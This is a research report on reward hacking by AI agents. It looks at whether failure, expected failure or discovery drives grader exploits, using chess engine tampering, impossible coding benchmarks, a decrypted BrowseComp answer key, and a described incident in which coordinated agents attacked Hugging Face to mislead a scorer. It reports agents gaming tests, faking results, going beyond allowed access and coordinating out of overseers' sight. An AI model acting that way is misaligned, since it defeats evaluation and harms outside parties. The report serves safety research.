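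Thaman also made harder versions of the tasks, with more data and tighter limits but the same available exploits. A typical successful honest run took 23 tool calls, up from 12. Exploit rates rose for all 13 models, from 0% to 1.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and from 13.9% to 22.3% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. The rise for Claude Sonnet 4.5 is too small to mean much alone, but the consistent rise across models is convincing. Harder tasks lead to more failures and also give a model more reason to avoid the honest route before trying it, and the rates alone can't separate these effects.

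The other 28% of episodes are probably a mix. In some, the model may have carried out the exploit without writing about it, and in others it may have described the action without giving a reason. A few may be false positives. Thaman checked 50 flagged runs by hand and found three in which agents had looked at the contents of a folder but not used what they found. At that rate, false positives would account for at most about 6 of the 28 percentage points.

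Silent exploits, those with no stated rationale, may also differ systematically from the rest. Baker and colleagues found that monitoring the reasoning worked well for complex exploits that need deliberation and less well for simple ones. If the silent episodes are mostly quick exploits that need no planning, a sample of stated rationales will make exploits look more deliberate than they are. There are enough silent episodes to affect the estimate. If half of the stated rationales were opening plans, opening plans would make up between 36% of all episodes (if none of the silent ones had them) and 64% (if all of them did).

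### Did the chess models wait until they were losing?

The chess experiments of Palisade Research, an AI safety organisation, seem well suited to studying when models turn to an exploit, because a game has a clear starting point and a visible state of play. In 2025, Palisade told several models to win against a "powerful chess engine" and gave them access to the computer running the game. The engine was Stockfish, which is far stronger than any of the models. *Reward hacking is becoming more sophisticated and deliberate in frontier LLMs* reports that o1-preview and DeepSeek R1 sometimes replaced the engine with a dummy opponent or overwrote the board with a winning position. These actions don't show when a model decided to cheat, since it could have changed the files before its first move or after losing its queen.

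A later rerun with o3 shows the order of events more clearly because the agent kept a journal with numbered entries. In one run, o3 spent the first entries exploring the files. At entry 8 it proposed looking for "loopholes" that would force a win "instead of out-playing Stockfish", and by entry 12 it had a complete plan. In another run, it learned the commands, started a game and confirmed that it was playing Black. At entry 16 it turned to the program's code because, it wrote, direct play was "unlikely to succeed".

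Neither account mentions a losing position, so in both runs o3 seems to have announced its intention because it expected to lose. The accounts are another language model's summaries, with short quotations from the journal, and two runs are too few to show how often this happens. But they resemble the excerpts from Baker and colleagues in which a model calls the work hard and turns to an exploit. An agent that expects to fail can give the same excuse as one that falls back on an exploit after failing, even before it has tried anything.

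### A coding scheme for intent statements

To turn such examples into rates, researchers would need to apply the same rules to every trace. They could separate the three kinds of exploit by finding each exploit, reading back to the first sentence that proposes it, and recording six things about that sentence.

| Field | What to record |
|---|---|
| Date | step number and normalised position |
| Earlier work | none; honest attempt under way; honest attempt failed; only an exploit failed |
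| Loophole | not yet seen; seen in this step or the one before; seen earlier |
| Stated reason | past failure; expected difficulty; convenience; the score; none |
| Commitment | considered; conditional; committed; rejected |
| Description | called an exploit; neutral; called legitimate |

The coder can then sort each committed statement into one of the three kinds defined earlier, and leave it unclassified if none fits. The coder records expected difficulty as a reason for an exploit but does not treat the exploit as a fallback on that basis, so the chess runs would not count as responses to losing.

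The coder should see the run only up to the sentence in question, to avoid judging it in hindsight. Two people should code each statement independently, and their raw agreement can be misleading if one kind of exploit dominates. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e),

where p_o is the share of statements on which the coders agree and p_e is the share on which they would agree by chance. Suppose that each coder labels 80% of statements as fallbacks, 10% as opening plans and 10% as opportunistic. They would agree on 66% by chance (0.8² + 0.1² + 0.1²). If they actually agree on 83%, kappa is only 0.5, which is much less impressive.

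Conditional plans are the hardest to classify. Suppose an agent writes at step 2, "If this fails, I will skip the tests", makes three honest attempts, and skips the tests at step 17. The agent had the idea from the start but acted on it only after failing. Researchers should give such runs their own category and record the step at which the agent wrote the plan and the step at which its condition was met. They should also check that the condition was met, because an agent may write "if this fails" and then exploit the grader without making a serious attempt. When an honest attempt succeeds, the agent doesn't use the planned exploit, so researchers also have to code honest runs to measure how common conditional plans are.

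Coders also need honest runs to find exploits that a model considered and rejected. In another run of the repeated chess experiment, with an instruction to win at all costs, the model listed changing the engine's behaviour as an option but went no further than reading files and help pages. This should be coded as considered but not intended. An agent that rejects an exploit at step 4 and adopts it at step 16, after several failures, would be more revealing. The coder should date its intent to step 16 and record the rejection as a separate event. Since the agent already knew about the loophole, discovering it can't explain the change, and failure becomes a much more plausible reason.

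Some models describe an exploit as legitimate. In one run of *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, DeepSeek-R1-Zero made up results for a model it had never trained, and described this as "prioritizing producing a valid submission given time constraints". An annotator who looked only for words such as "cheat" would miss this exploit. Annotators should therefore identify exploits from the task and the agent's actions, and record the model's own description separately.

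A reader can notice the behaviour and still mislabel it. Baker and colleagues describe two runs in which GPT-4o identified what the agent had done but didn't flag it. In one, the agent had also written some working code, and in the other GPT-4o classed the features the agent had skipped as optional. A reader can also wrongly flag an honest workaround because the model called it a "hack", since programmers use that word for any inelegant fix.

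## Does failure cause the exploit?

Agents exploit graders more often on many hard tasks than on easier ones, but no published experiment has isolated failure as the cause. Some exploits happen before the agent has failed at anything, and others may happen late only because the agent took a while to find a loophole.

### What a hard task changes

Some of the highest rates of attempted exploits come from METR's work on difficult tasks. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) drew on tests of public models and of the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Agents "routinely attempted to cheat" on the hardest tasks, according to passages quoted in *Landmark new METR report* (2026), a transcript from the careers charity 80,000 Hours. On one programming task, Claude Opus 4.6 attempted an exploit in about 80% of its runs once the task was hard enough.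 Companies report much lower rates for their own models, and 80,000 Hours explains the gap by saying that rates get this high only on very hard or impossible tasks.

*Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), describes an extreme case. A setup mistake had made one of the institute's cybersecurity tests impossible, and the model tried so persistently to cheat that it ran code on an outside service to try to reach the institute's own systems. But every model in the analysis attempted to cheat in at least some runs, so a broken task is not a precondition for cheating.

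Exploits can be more common in runs with failures even if failure doesn't cause them, because hard tasks can lead to both. Hard tasks produce longer runs, which give an agent more time to come across a loophole. Suppose that 1,000 runs are on easy tasks and 1,000 on hard ones, and that a fifth of the easy runs and four-fifths of the hard runs contain a failed attempt. Suppose also that failure has no effect on the exploit rate, which is 2% on easy tasks and 20% on hard ones. Exploits would still be about three times as common in runs with a failure (16.4%) as in runs without one (5.6%).

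Something similar happens with the length of real runs. *Beyond Resolution Rates* (2026), a study of coding agents, found that each agent took more steps when it failed than when it succeeded. But every agent also took more steps on harder tasks, and when the study compared only runs on the same task, the agents that succeeded took more steps than those that failed.

Comparing models doesn't isolate the effect of failure, because models differ in other ways too. *EvilGenie* (2025), a benchmark of programming problems, found that models that solved more problems generally had lower exploit rates. Those models failed less, but they also differed in training, and their exploits may have moved to tasks harder than those in the benchmark. Roth and colleagues' games don't show the same pattern. Of the 12 models ranked, Gemma 4 31B had the lowest win rate in exploit-free games, about 40%, and used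 exploits in 9% of runs. GLM-5.1 won more of these games, 57%, but used exploits in 26% of runs.

Failure doesn't lead every model to an exploit. *SWE-Marathon* found no exploit attempts in the failed Claude Opus 4.7 runs it analysed. For GPT-5.5, an exploit was the main failure mode in 24% of failed runs with one agent program and 57% with another. These figures don't establish whether the failure or the exploit came first, because the exploit itself could be the reason a run counted as a failure.

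A hard task can therefore raise the exploit rate in at least three ways:

- Failures experienced: the agent has tried and failed, which makes it more willing to use an exploit.
- Failure expected: the agent judges at the outset that honest work is unlikely to succeed.
- Time to explore: the run lasts longer, so the agent has more chances to find a loophole.

Only the first matches the definition of a fallback. A hard task also takes more work to solve honestly, so an agent may prefer a shortcut even when it expects to succeed. Most experiments can't separate this wish to save work from an expectation of failure.

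### Do failed attempts add anything?

One way to deal with task difficulty is to make honest success impossible on every task. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) did this with two existing sets of coding tasks by changing each task's tests to contradict its written specification. The sets were LiveCodeBench, which contains short programming problems, and SWE-bench, which contains bugs from real software projects with many files.

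Zhong and colleagues altered the tests in two ways. In the "one-off" version, one test expects a wrong answer. If the correct result of f(2) is 4, the test might expect 5. In the "conflicting" version, the original test stays and a second test expects 5, so no ordinary function can pass both. For the SWE-bench tasks, they ran the altered tests on the known correct fix and on an empty one, and removed any task where either passed. This left 349 tasks in each version. The main instructions were to follow the specification, leave the tests alone, and stop and explain if a test was flawed, so any pass required an exploit.

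GPT-5 passed 76% of the one-off SWE-bench tasks but only 2.9% of the one-off LiveCodeBench tasks. On the conflicting SWE-bench tasks, GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and o3 had similar rates of 54%, 50% and 49%. Zhong and colleagues then changed one part of the setup at a time:

| Change on the conflicting SWE-bench tasks | Model | Exploit rate before | Exploit rate after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated submissions with feedback | average of all models | 33% | 38% |
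| Looser instructions | GPT-5 | 54% | 66% |
| Looser instructions | Claude Opus 4.1 | 50% | 55% |
| Option to stop and report the problem | GPT-5 | 54% | 9% |
| Option to stop and report the problem | o3 | 49% | 12% |

The first row bears most directly on failure. Agents could submit up to ten times and learned after each submission which tests had failed. Zhong and colleagues plausibly suggest that models may be more inclined to cheat after honest attempts fail. But the exploit rate counts only exploits that work, so it could also rise because agents can use later submissions to repair a failed exploit. More submissions raised the honest pass rate on the unaltered tasks too, from 80% to 83%. Feedback also directs the agent to the test that contradicts the specification. Some of the five-point rise may reflect greater willingness to exploit after failure, but the experiment can't show how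 much.

An agent that submits only once may still have failed earlier. In the SWE-bench setup, agents had tools for running code, so they could see tests fail before submitting.

The option to stop had a much larger effect. An agent that found an error in the task could submit a fixed phrase asking for human intervention, which ended the run at once. Most exploits by GPT-5 and o3 seem to have depended on the lack of an accepted way to finish without a pass. The option made much less difference for Claude Opus 4.1. Part of the effect could come simply from runs ending earlier, since an agent that stops at turn 3 can't use an exploit it would otherwise have used at turn 8.

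In this benchmark, agents exploited the impossible version of a SWE-bench task more often when the original task was easier. Zhong and colleagues point out that an agent may need to understand a complicated project even to cheat on it. On an easy task, an agent can soon have everything working except the altered test, but on a hard task it may never get that far. Difficulty can therefore prevent exploits as well as encourage them.

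*Truthgate* (Ghosh, 2026) directly examined whether repeated test failures precede an exploit. In 55 of 360 runs by three Claude 5.5 models on the one-off LiveCodeBench tasks, the agent exploited the grader by writing a special case into its program to satisfy the altered test. The median exploit came at the model's fourth turn. In 16 of the 55 runs, the agent included the special case in its first version of the program, before running any tests.

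Ghosh measured whether runs with exploits had longer streaks of failed tests than runs without them. The measure, AUROC, is the probability that a randomly chosen run with an exploit has a longer streak than a randomly chosen run without one, with ties counting half. A value of 0.5 means that streak length does not distinguish the two groups. The AUROC was 0.517, with a 95% interval from 0.407 to 0.621. Because an exploit ends a streak, Ghosh also compared the runs at the same turn, which gave 0.439. A second set of runs by Claude Sonnet 5.5 gave 0.446 with this matching and 0.634 without it, and the interval for 0.634 again included 0.5.

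This is good evidence that repeated failure isn't needed for an exploit on short tasks where the obstacle is easy to see. Ghosh describes agents opening the test file, seeing the contradiction and writing a special case for it. But the analysis was exploratory, and a median of four turns leaves little time to fail repeatedly. In a run of several hours, an agent might not meet the obstacle until it had made many honest attempts. The record also lacks the models' reasoning, so in some of the 16 early exploits the agent could have expected to fail, and in others it could have simply found the exploit easier.

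Ozer and Nti came closer to manipulating failure itself. In the second part of their study, which they registered in advance, five models worked on 20 small Python tasks, each with five tests, one of which contradicted the specification. The models did each task under three conditions: no added pressure, pressure from repeated failure, and a threat of shutdown. GPT-5.6 Sol used an exploit in 86% of its runs, Qwen3.7-Plus in 69% and DeepSeek V4 Pro in 65%. Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 never did.

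The effect of pressure was not statistically significant after correction for testing several hypotheses, but there could still be a modest effect. Each model had 40 runs at each level of pressure, so the three models that used exploits had a combined 120 runs per level. That was enough to reliably detect a difference of about 15 percentage points, but the study would probably miss a difference of 5 points. GPT-5.6 Sol also exploited the tests so often that pressure could not have raised its rate much further.

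The models also seem to have been told about the repeated failures. In the first part of the study, Ozer and Nti put a model under strain by telling it that it had already failed several times, which is different from having it watch three repairs fail. Each step up in pressure there raised by 40% the odds that a model would choose a shortcut in a written dilemma, so the answers were more sensitive to pressure than the later behaviour was.

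Clearer instructions had a far larger effect than pressure. Ozer and Nti later told seven models, in one added sentence, that the specification takes priority over any test that contradicts it. None of the 280 runs contained an exploit, although half included the repeated-failure pressure. The models had previously been told to follow the specification, but also that the task would be accepted when all tests passed. Many of the earlier exploits may have been the models' way of resolving that conflict.

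The best evidence that failure matters separately from difficulty comes from a model's internal activity. *Breaking Bad* (2026) found that suppressing a pattern associated with a task going badly cut the exploit rate from 97% to 39%, while suppressing patterns associated with an impossible task or with hard but successful work cut it only to 80% and 77%, respectively. This result doesn't distinguish past failure from expected failure, because either can make a task seem to be going badly.

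### Expecting to fail

Roth and colleagues' games provide better evidence about expected failure, partly by accident. They tested five models on three games at five levels of difficulty, running each combination ten times. In every game, the agent could look through files where it might find the solution or a bug in the game's code.

| Game | What changes | Easiest level | Hardest level |
|---|---|---|---|
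| Wordle | guesses allowed | 6 | 2 |
| Tower of Hanoi | disks to move | 3 | 7 |
| 15-Puzzle | random moves used to shuffle the board | 5 | 50 |

Exploit rates rose steadily with difficulty for most models and games. In Tower of Hanoi, the rise is hard to interpret. The shortest solution with n disks takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so the easiest level needs at least 7 moves and the hardest at least 127. A longer game gives the agent more opportunities to make mistakes, more time to explore its environment and more work that an exploit would let it skip.

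Wordle is different because the harder versions give the agent fewer chances to fail. With two guesses, it can be wrong only once before its last guess. Reading files doesn't use guesses, so the harder version doesn't directly change how much the agent can explore. Past failure is therefore a poor explanation for the extra exploits in hard Wordle, and the expectation of failure is a much better one.

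A published run with a two-guess limit fits this explanation. The model read the game's source code before making a guess and noted that it had only two attempts. It then found that the program completes a short guess with letters from the secret word, and wrote that it would exploit this. At that point it had not lost a game or made a wrong guess. The run doesn't prove that the low number of guesses was the reason, since the model opened the code before it wrote anything about the limit.

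Rewording a chess task had a similar effect in *CheatBench* (2026), a benchmark that compares nine agents. The original prompt asked agents to beat the best available chess programs. Cheating fell sharply when a new version asked them to demonstrate their ability against other players instead. The new wording suggests a weaker opponent, but it also drops the demand to win, so either change could explain the result. 80,000 Hours cites a case from Anthropic in which a model decided that a cryptographic puzzle would be too difficult to solve and tried to trick the checker instead.

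Other attempts to change agents' expectations had very little effect on how often they used exploits. In two-player games, Roth and colleagues told agents that their opponent was very weak, very capable or cutting-edge. For most models, the exploit rate changed by less than one standard error. An agent that uses exploits because it expects to lose should use more of them against a stronger opponent. But the agents were playing copies of themselves, and a few words about the opponent may not have changed what they expected.

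Threats did not help to produce exploits either. One set of prompts only told the models to win, another promised rewards and punishments, and a third said that the model's existence depended on winning and that it would be replaced if it failed. The exploit rate changed only slightly between the three, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro used exploits less often under the stronger threats. Roth and colleagues call this counterintuitive, but with 30 runs per model at each level, a 20-point difference could easily be chance. A threat makes failure worse for the agent without making it more likely. The small effect of threats therefore suggests that the agent's chances of honest success matter more than the stakes, but the samples are too small to be confident.

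### Time to find a loophole

Roth and colleagues also varied how hard the loophole was to find while leaving the game unchanged. In Wordle, they used six levels of concealment for a file containing the solution. The prompt gave the file's location at the easiest level, while at the hardest the file was encrypted and hidden among many others. They ran each model 30 times at each level.

Exploit rates fell as the file became harder to find. Qwen3.6-Plus and Kimi K2.5 used it in every run when the prompt gave its location and in no runs at any other level. The honest game was equally difficult at every level, so expected failure can't explain these differences, and these two models' use of the exploit depended almost entirely on knowing about it.

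The same question arises in the ten-game Wordle runs described earlier, 20 each by GPT-5-Codex, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. If frustration caused the first exploits that came late in a run, they should tend to follow losses. Roth and colleagues report a mixture of wins and losses before them, which suggests that the cause was discovering the exploit rather than frustration.

The evidence would be stronger with a count of how many first exploits came immediately after a loss. Suppose a model wins 70% of its honest games. Even if losing has no effect, about 30% of its first exploits will follow a loss, so only a share well above that, such as 60%, would suggest that losses matter.

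Failure can prompt the search that leads an agent to discover an exploit, so failure and discovery aren't always rival explanations. In one Wordle run, Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote that it was searching the system files for the secret word because deduction seemed unlikely to work "with only one guess remaining". In another, it found the short-word bug but rejected it because using it would break the rules. It went back to ordinary guessing, then began to investigate where the program stored the secret word when it had one guess left. Since it had already rejected one loophole, discovery alone can't explain why it later looked for another. Claude Sonnet 4.6, by contrast, sometimes checked the files for hints right after reading the rules.

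After the first exploit, failure becomes even less important. Once the Wordle agents had used the solution file, they nearly always reread it, though this could mean only that some runs had agents more inclined to use exploits. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (2026) tested the effect of an earlier exploit by controlling what agents saw. Of the agents shown an accepted cheat on their first problem, 70% cheated on a second problem, compared with 32% of agents shown no such example. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rate was 39%. So a successful exploit in the conversation seems to make the next one more likely, even on a different problem. Studies of the effect of failure should therefore count only the first exploit in each run.

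Having time to look for a loophole may not be enough to make agents cheat. In small pilot experiments, *BAITBENCH* found less cheating on open-ended tasks, where agents had plenty of time but could always try another honest step, such as adjusting a minor setting. Nobody repeated these pilots across many agents or runs, so they are only weak evidence that running out of honest options makes cheating more likely.

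### An experiment that would separate the causes

To isolate the effect of experiencing failure, researchers would have to place failures in an agent's context while keeping the task, the number of steps and the agent's knowledge of the loophole the same. No study found so far has done this.

The invented task from earlier, in which an agent writes a function to convert durations into seconds, would be suitable. Researchers could stop each run at step 10 and replace the history up to that point. In every version, eleven of the twelve tests now pass, and the agent has ten steps left. Only the history or the instructions differ:

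| Version | History in the context | Scoring script seen? | Added information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progress | three repairs, each of which fixed some tests | yes | none |
| Failure | one successful repair, then three that failed on the last test | yes | none |
| Warning | same as Progress | yes | few agents pass the last test honestly |
| No loophole seen | same as Progress | no, the agent read another file | none |

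The history in the failure version has one more repair, so the other versions would need an extra neutral step to keep the length equal. Let F be the number of failed repairs on the last test, D the task, S the step and L whether the agent has seen the loophole. The effect of failure is then

P(exploit | do(F = 3), D, S, L) − P(exploit | do(F = 0), D, S, L),

where "do" means that the researchers set the number of failures themselves. In the table, this is the difference between the failure and progress versions. Comparing the warning version with the progress version gives the effect of expected failure. Comparing the progress version with the one where the agent hasn't seen the loophole gives the effect of discovery. Researchers could then vary the number of steps left to see how much extra time contributes.

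After three failed repairs, an agent has good reason to think that a fourth will fail, so the failure version changes its expectations too. Researchers could ask separate copies of the agent at step 10 how likely an honest pass is, and adjust the warning until the copies in the warning and failure versions gave the same estimate. If agents in the failure version still used more exploits, the failures would have some effect beyond lowering expectations. This test works only if the agent's estimates are meaningful, which the researchers would have to check against its actual success rate.

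The inserted histories should come from the model's own earlier runs, since a model may react differently to text it wouldn't have written. The files must also match the history, or the agent will discover the change when it runs the tests again. If 20% of agents used an exploit in the progress version and 30% did in the failure version, researchers would need about 290 runs of each version to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

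Wordle would be an easier place to start, because Roth and colleagues' software already detects exploits automatically. Two groups of agents could face the same last guess with the same letters known, one group after losing three games and the other after winning three.

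## Can a fallback grow into a long plan within one run?

An exploit that starts as a fallback can grow into a project lasting hours or days, as two incidents from 2026 show. In one, Claude Opus 4.6 gave up on an ordinary web search and started looking for the answer key to the test it was taking. In the other, agents at OpenAI worked together for days to mislead a scorer, and hundreds of them attacked the company Hugging Face in the process.

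An agent is planning, in this sense, when it takes steps that can't raise its score by themselves in order to make a later exploit possible. Skipping the failing tests in the invented example needs no plan because it takes only one edit. To use an answer key, an agent has to work out which test it is taking, find the key and read it, and the early steps don't raise its score without the later ones. METR found exploits spread over several submissions when it evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol, but its account left open whether the model intended them from the start.

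### Claude Opus 4.6 and the BrowseComp answer key

BrowseComp tests how well AI models find information that is hard to locate on the web. In March 2026, Anthropic disclosed that Claude Opus 4.6, running as a group of cooperating agents, had identified the benchmark on two of its 1,266 questions and decrypted the answers. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 saw through an AI test, cracked the encryption* relays the order of events:

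| Stage | What the model did |
|---|---|
| Honest search | searched dozens of platforms in twelve languages, in one case processing about 30 million tokens (word fragments), with hundreds of failed searches |
| Change of approach | proposed "a completely new approach" and guessed that the question came from GAIA, another benchmark |
| Suspicion of a test | took the question's "extremely specific nature" as a sign that someone had contrived it, and considered that it might have no answer |
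| Identification | worked through a list of known benchmarks, ruled out GAIA after checking 122 of its questions, and sent sub-agents to look for BrowseComp |
| Answer key | found that it couldn't read the first copy, looked for another, and decrypted all 1,266 answers |
| Submission | confirmed the answer with a normal web search in one case, and submitted it directly in the other |

The change of approach fits the definition of a fallback about as well as any published example. The model could see the question's odd wording from its first step, so discovery alone can't explain why it turned to the idea of a test only after hundreds of failures. But the long search also gave it more time to think about the question.

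It is harder to say when the model decided to take the answers. An honest agent could also guess that a question comes from GAIA, since knowing the benchmark could help it see what kind of answer to give. The model also considered that the question might be unanswerable and might test whether an AI would admit defeat, which would have given it an honest way out. It formed the plan to get the key sometime after these guesses, and its intention was clear by the time it sent sub-agents to find out how BrowseComp protected its answers.

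The model tried the same strategy on 16 other questions and failed each time because of technical obstacles. In total, it tried the strategy on 18 of 1,266 questions (1.4%) and succeeded on two. In four cases, the model stopped looking for the answer, searched only for the benchmark, and never gave a usable answer. An agent whose fallback grows into a plan can therefore lose any remaining chance of solving the task honestly.

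The Decoder also gives rates of 0.87% for groups of agents and 0.24% for single agents, but these are weak evidence that groups are more inclined to go after an answer key, because they probably include leaked answers that the model came across without looking for them. 0.87% of 1,266 is 11, not 18. Anthropic gives the same figure in a correction to the model's system card, the document it publishes with a new model, where 11 is the number of unintended solutions of any kind in the multi-agent runs.

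Anthropic removed the leaks and reran those 11 questions, and the model still got eight right. The two questions where it had used the key could both be among the three it got wrong, so the rerun doesn't show whether more honest searching would have worked.

Anthropic doesn't regard the behaviour as an alignment failure, because nobody had restricted how the model could search. It is still a grader exploit in this report's sense, because the model obtained the answers the grader checks against.

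### The Hugging Face incident

ExploitGym gives an agent a program with a known security flaw and asks it to use that flaw to retrieve hidden data, which serves as the answer. The benchmark's developers estimate that the specified flaw can't be used to retrieve the data in about 30–40% of the programs, which makes those tasks unintentionally impossible.

In July 2026, OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym. It meant to isolate them from one another, but about 1,200 found a way to communicate through a shared message board, and about 700 of those then attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, reconstructed the events from about 1,300 transcripts and a copy of the board. Two of them work at METR and one at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation.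 About 95% of the agents involved ran on an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent, and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol.

| Time (UTC) | What happened |
|---|---|
| 7–8 July | The runs begin. Agents, usually ones with impossible tasks, start looking for ways to cheat and notice signs of other agents |
| 8 July, late evening | One agent starts the main message board by asking for ideas |
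| Next few hours | Agents work out a general way to produce the answer to any task, but believe the scorer will reject it |
| 9 July, morning | A newly arrived agent takes over the first agent's notes and begins assigning work on misleading the scorer |
| 10 July | Some agents try to get private data from Hugging Face |
| 11 July | Agents break into Hugging Face's systems, and hundreds switch to the attack |
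| 12 July, about 01:30 | Many runs stop at once, including those of all the main coordinators |
| 13 July | Hugging Face shuts out the remaining agents |

The agents kept working for days after the first night because they had wrongly concluded from a paper about the benchmark that the scorer would read their transcripts and disqualify any answer they hadn't obtained through the specified flaw. OpenAI's version of the benchmark had no such check. Wijk and colleagues believe an agent could have gotten a perfect score just by submitting the answer it had worked out.

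If the agents had known this, many of their transcripts would probably show a short fallback, in which the agent met an impossible task, used a trick and submitted the result. Their plans grew longer because they saw another obstacle between the trick and the score. The length of these plans is therefore poor evidence of how strongly the agents were inclined to cheat at the start.

### Did the first agents turn to cheating only after failing?

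OpenAI found that no model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks in its evaluations. These made up 22% of the benchmark but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board, so agents were about 47 times as likely to discuss an unsolved task there as a solved one.

However, this doesn't isolate the effect of experiencing failure. OpenAI also found that agents were more likely to join the board the longer it let them work, so extra time to explore could explain part of the pattern. An expectation of failure could also explain part of it.

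Most agents with impossible tasks may never have used the board. If OpenAI ran at least 20,000 agents and spread the tasks evenly, more than 4,000 had one of the unsolved tasks, but only about 1,200 agents used the board. An impossible task did not lead every agent into the joint project, and some of the others may have cheated alone or given up.

The agent that started the board, which called itself PHASEONE10841, is the best-documented early case. It was exploring a shared system for anything that might help it cheat. About seven hours later, it had concluded that its task was impossible, because the target program discarded the output of the flaw the agent was supposed to use. It then asked other agents for ideas. The agent seems to have started looking for a way to cheat before it was sure that honest work couldn't succeed. A coder who read only the request for help would miss the earlier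 search and record a simple fallback.

### Later agents could find a plan waiting

About ten hours after the board began, another agent arrived with the same task and far more budget left. Wijk and colleagues call it PHASEONE[big], with part of the name redacted. The new agent asked PHASEONE10841 for its notes and received a file of findings and unfinished projects. After reading the file, it reasoned that it didn't need to check one line of inquiry because its predecessor already had.

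PHASEONE[big] then split the problem into parts and assigned them to other agents. It sought ways to make an answer look legitimate to the scorer and to remove the evidence that it had already seen the answer by other means. While active, it sent roughly a tenth of all the assignments on the board. Wijk and colleagues sampled 30 agents at random and found that nine had received work traceable to it.

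Agents found different messages on the board depending on when they arrived. In the first hours, most messages came from agents helping one another find valid solutions, which was against the rules but still aimed at the task. By 10 July, most messages were about ways to mislead the scorer. On the afternoon of 11 July, about 60% were about the attack on Hugging Face, and agents that found the board during this period joined the attack very quickly. More than 90% of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack took part in it.

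Wijk and colleagues give no count of what the late arrivals had tried before they found the board. Indirect evidence suggests that many had already run into trouble. Agents usually came across the board while looking for a way to cheat on a task that had turned out to be impossible, and one agent, on finding it, hoped the others had already solved the issue it was facing. Some may still have found the board before making a serious attempt.

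A typical agent that joined late therefore probably abandoned honest work for its own reasons, then adopted a plan other agents had made. Its transcript would show it running into difficulty, searching, discovering the plan, and then joining. By the definitions used so far, the search looks like a fallback and the decision to join looks opportunistic, while the plan itself first appears in a different agent's run.

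Inherited notes don't always have such a strong effect. In the experiment described earlier on how cheating spreads, a cheating agent's notes made a fresh agent only slightly more likely to cheat. The agents on the board were more self-selected, because most had found it by looking for a way to cheat. They could also ask questions, receive assignments and see hundreds of others taking part.

### How agents justified joining

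Wijk and colleagues had AI agents tag the reasons that 100 agents gave for joining the attack during its busiest hour. An agent could have several reasons:

| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions, or records of other runs | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or access | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
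| Resetting the target program | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

These categories describe what the agents hoped to gain but don't explain why they had stopped trying to solve their tasks honestly. The clearest explanation comes from an agent that acknowledged the attack was out of scope and continued: "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." The impossible task is the reason one would expect for a fallback, but the agent could cite its peers only because it had found others already taking part in the attack.

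OpenAI says the agents were trying to cheat by finding solutions online, but the outside investigators, Wijk and colleagues, think most wanted to learn how the scorer worked. This was tagged as the main motive for about 60% of the agents, compared with about 30% for finding solutions or other agents' records. The investigators' reading fits the history better, since the agents could already produce answers and many were sure that their tasks had no legitimate solution. But 89 of the 100 agents also showed an interest in solutions or records, and the investigators had no time to check the tags closely.

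Taking a solution counts as an ordinary exploit, whereas breaking into a company to learn about a scorer in order to mislead it later counts as a step in a plan. But many agents had no clear idea how the attack would help them. One that became a leading coordinator reasoned that logs from failed runs might still contain something new, and that it had enough budget left to help the others.

Some agents kept working for the group after giving up on their own scores. Agents that had seen their answers by illegitimate means thought they were already disqualified, and other agents asked them to try things that would probably ruin their runs. One agent with a very large budget left hesitated, then gave a reason that had little to do with its own task: "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational."

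Another agent on the same project made the opposite choice, putting its own result ahead of the group. It had proposed a way to learn about the scorer from agents that had already submitted their work. As its own submission approached, it estimated that a more ambitious version would help in fewer than 5% of cases and might carry a risk of more than 20%, so it dropped the idea. Any persistence here may or may not reflect a lasting goal.

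### What the refusals looked like

Only one documented agent refused to take part at all. In the investigators' paraphrase, it concluded that another agent was carrying out malicious activity, possibly to reach hidden records, and that it should stay away. Its reasoning was about the act itself, and nothing in the passage suggests that it was more likely than the others to solve its own task.

Other agents set narrower limits. One decided not to restart or delete Hugging Face's machines, citing serious ethical risks, but kept using its access. Another asked the board for permission to email the owner of a private dataset, and an agent vetoed the request as social engineering (manipulating a person). The agent that vetoed it appears to be the one that first broke into Hugging Face's systems.

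The number of full refusals could be higher. Up to about 50 of the 533 agents present before the attack didn't join it, but some may have been busy with something else. A search of all the transcripts found three to six agents that considered alerting a human, but none that did. One noted finding exposed credentials and decided that reporting them wasn't its task.

These passages show that agents could recognise the attack as wrong while it was under way. Most continued with the plan anyway, either changing a detail or making an excuse and changing nothing.

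### Limits of the evidence

Wijk and colleagues' investigation concentrated on 7 to 13 July, and their agreement with OpenAI did not cover how the behaviour arose in training or whether it was part of a wider pattern. This is a serious gap for a study of timing. OpenAI reports that agents had been using improvised message boards in training since May, so an idea that first appears in one transcript may not have been new to the model.

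The investigators also couldn't run the main model themselves, and OpenAI allowed them to publish only thirty verbatim pieces of reasoning, so many of the published statements are paraphrases. Paraphrases show roughly what an agent was thinking, but someone classifying the statements needs the original words to tell "this is impossible" from "this looks hard."

AI agents did most of the transcript reading, because many transcripts ran to millions of tokens. These agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the incident. They made errors that went unnoticed for some time, and often adopted the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript they were reading. This could make excuses such as an impossible task or a wish to help others sound more convincing than they were. Wijk and colleagues noticed no specific case of deliberate deception but couldn't rule it out.

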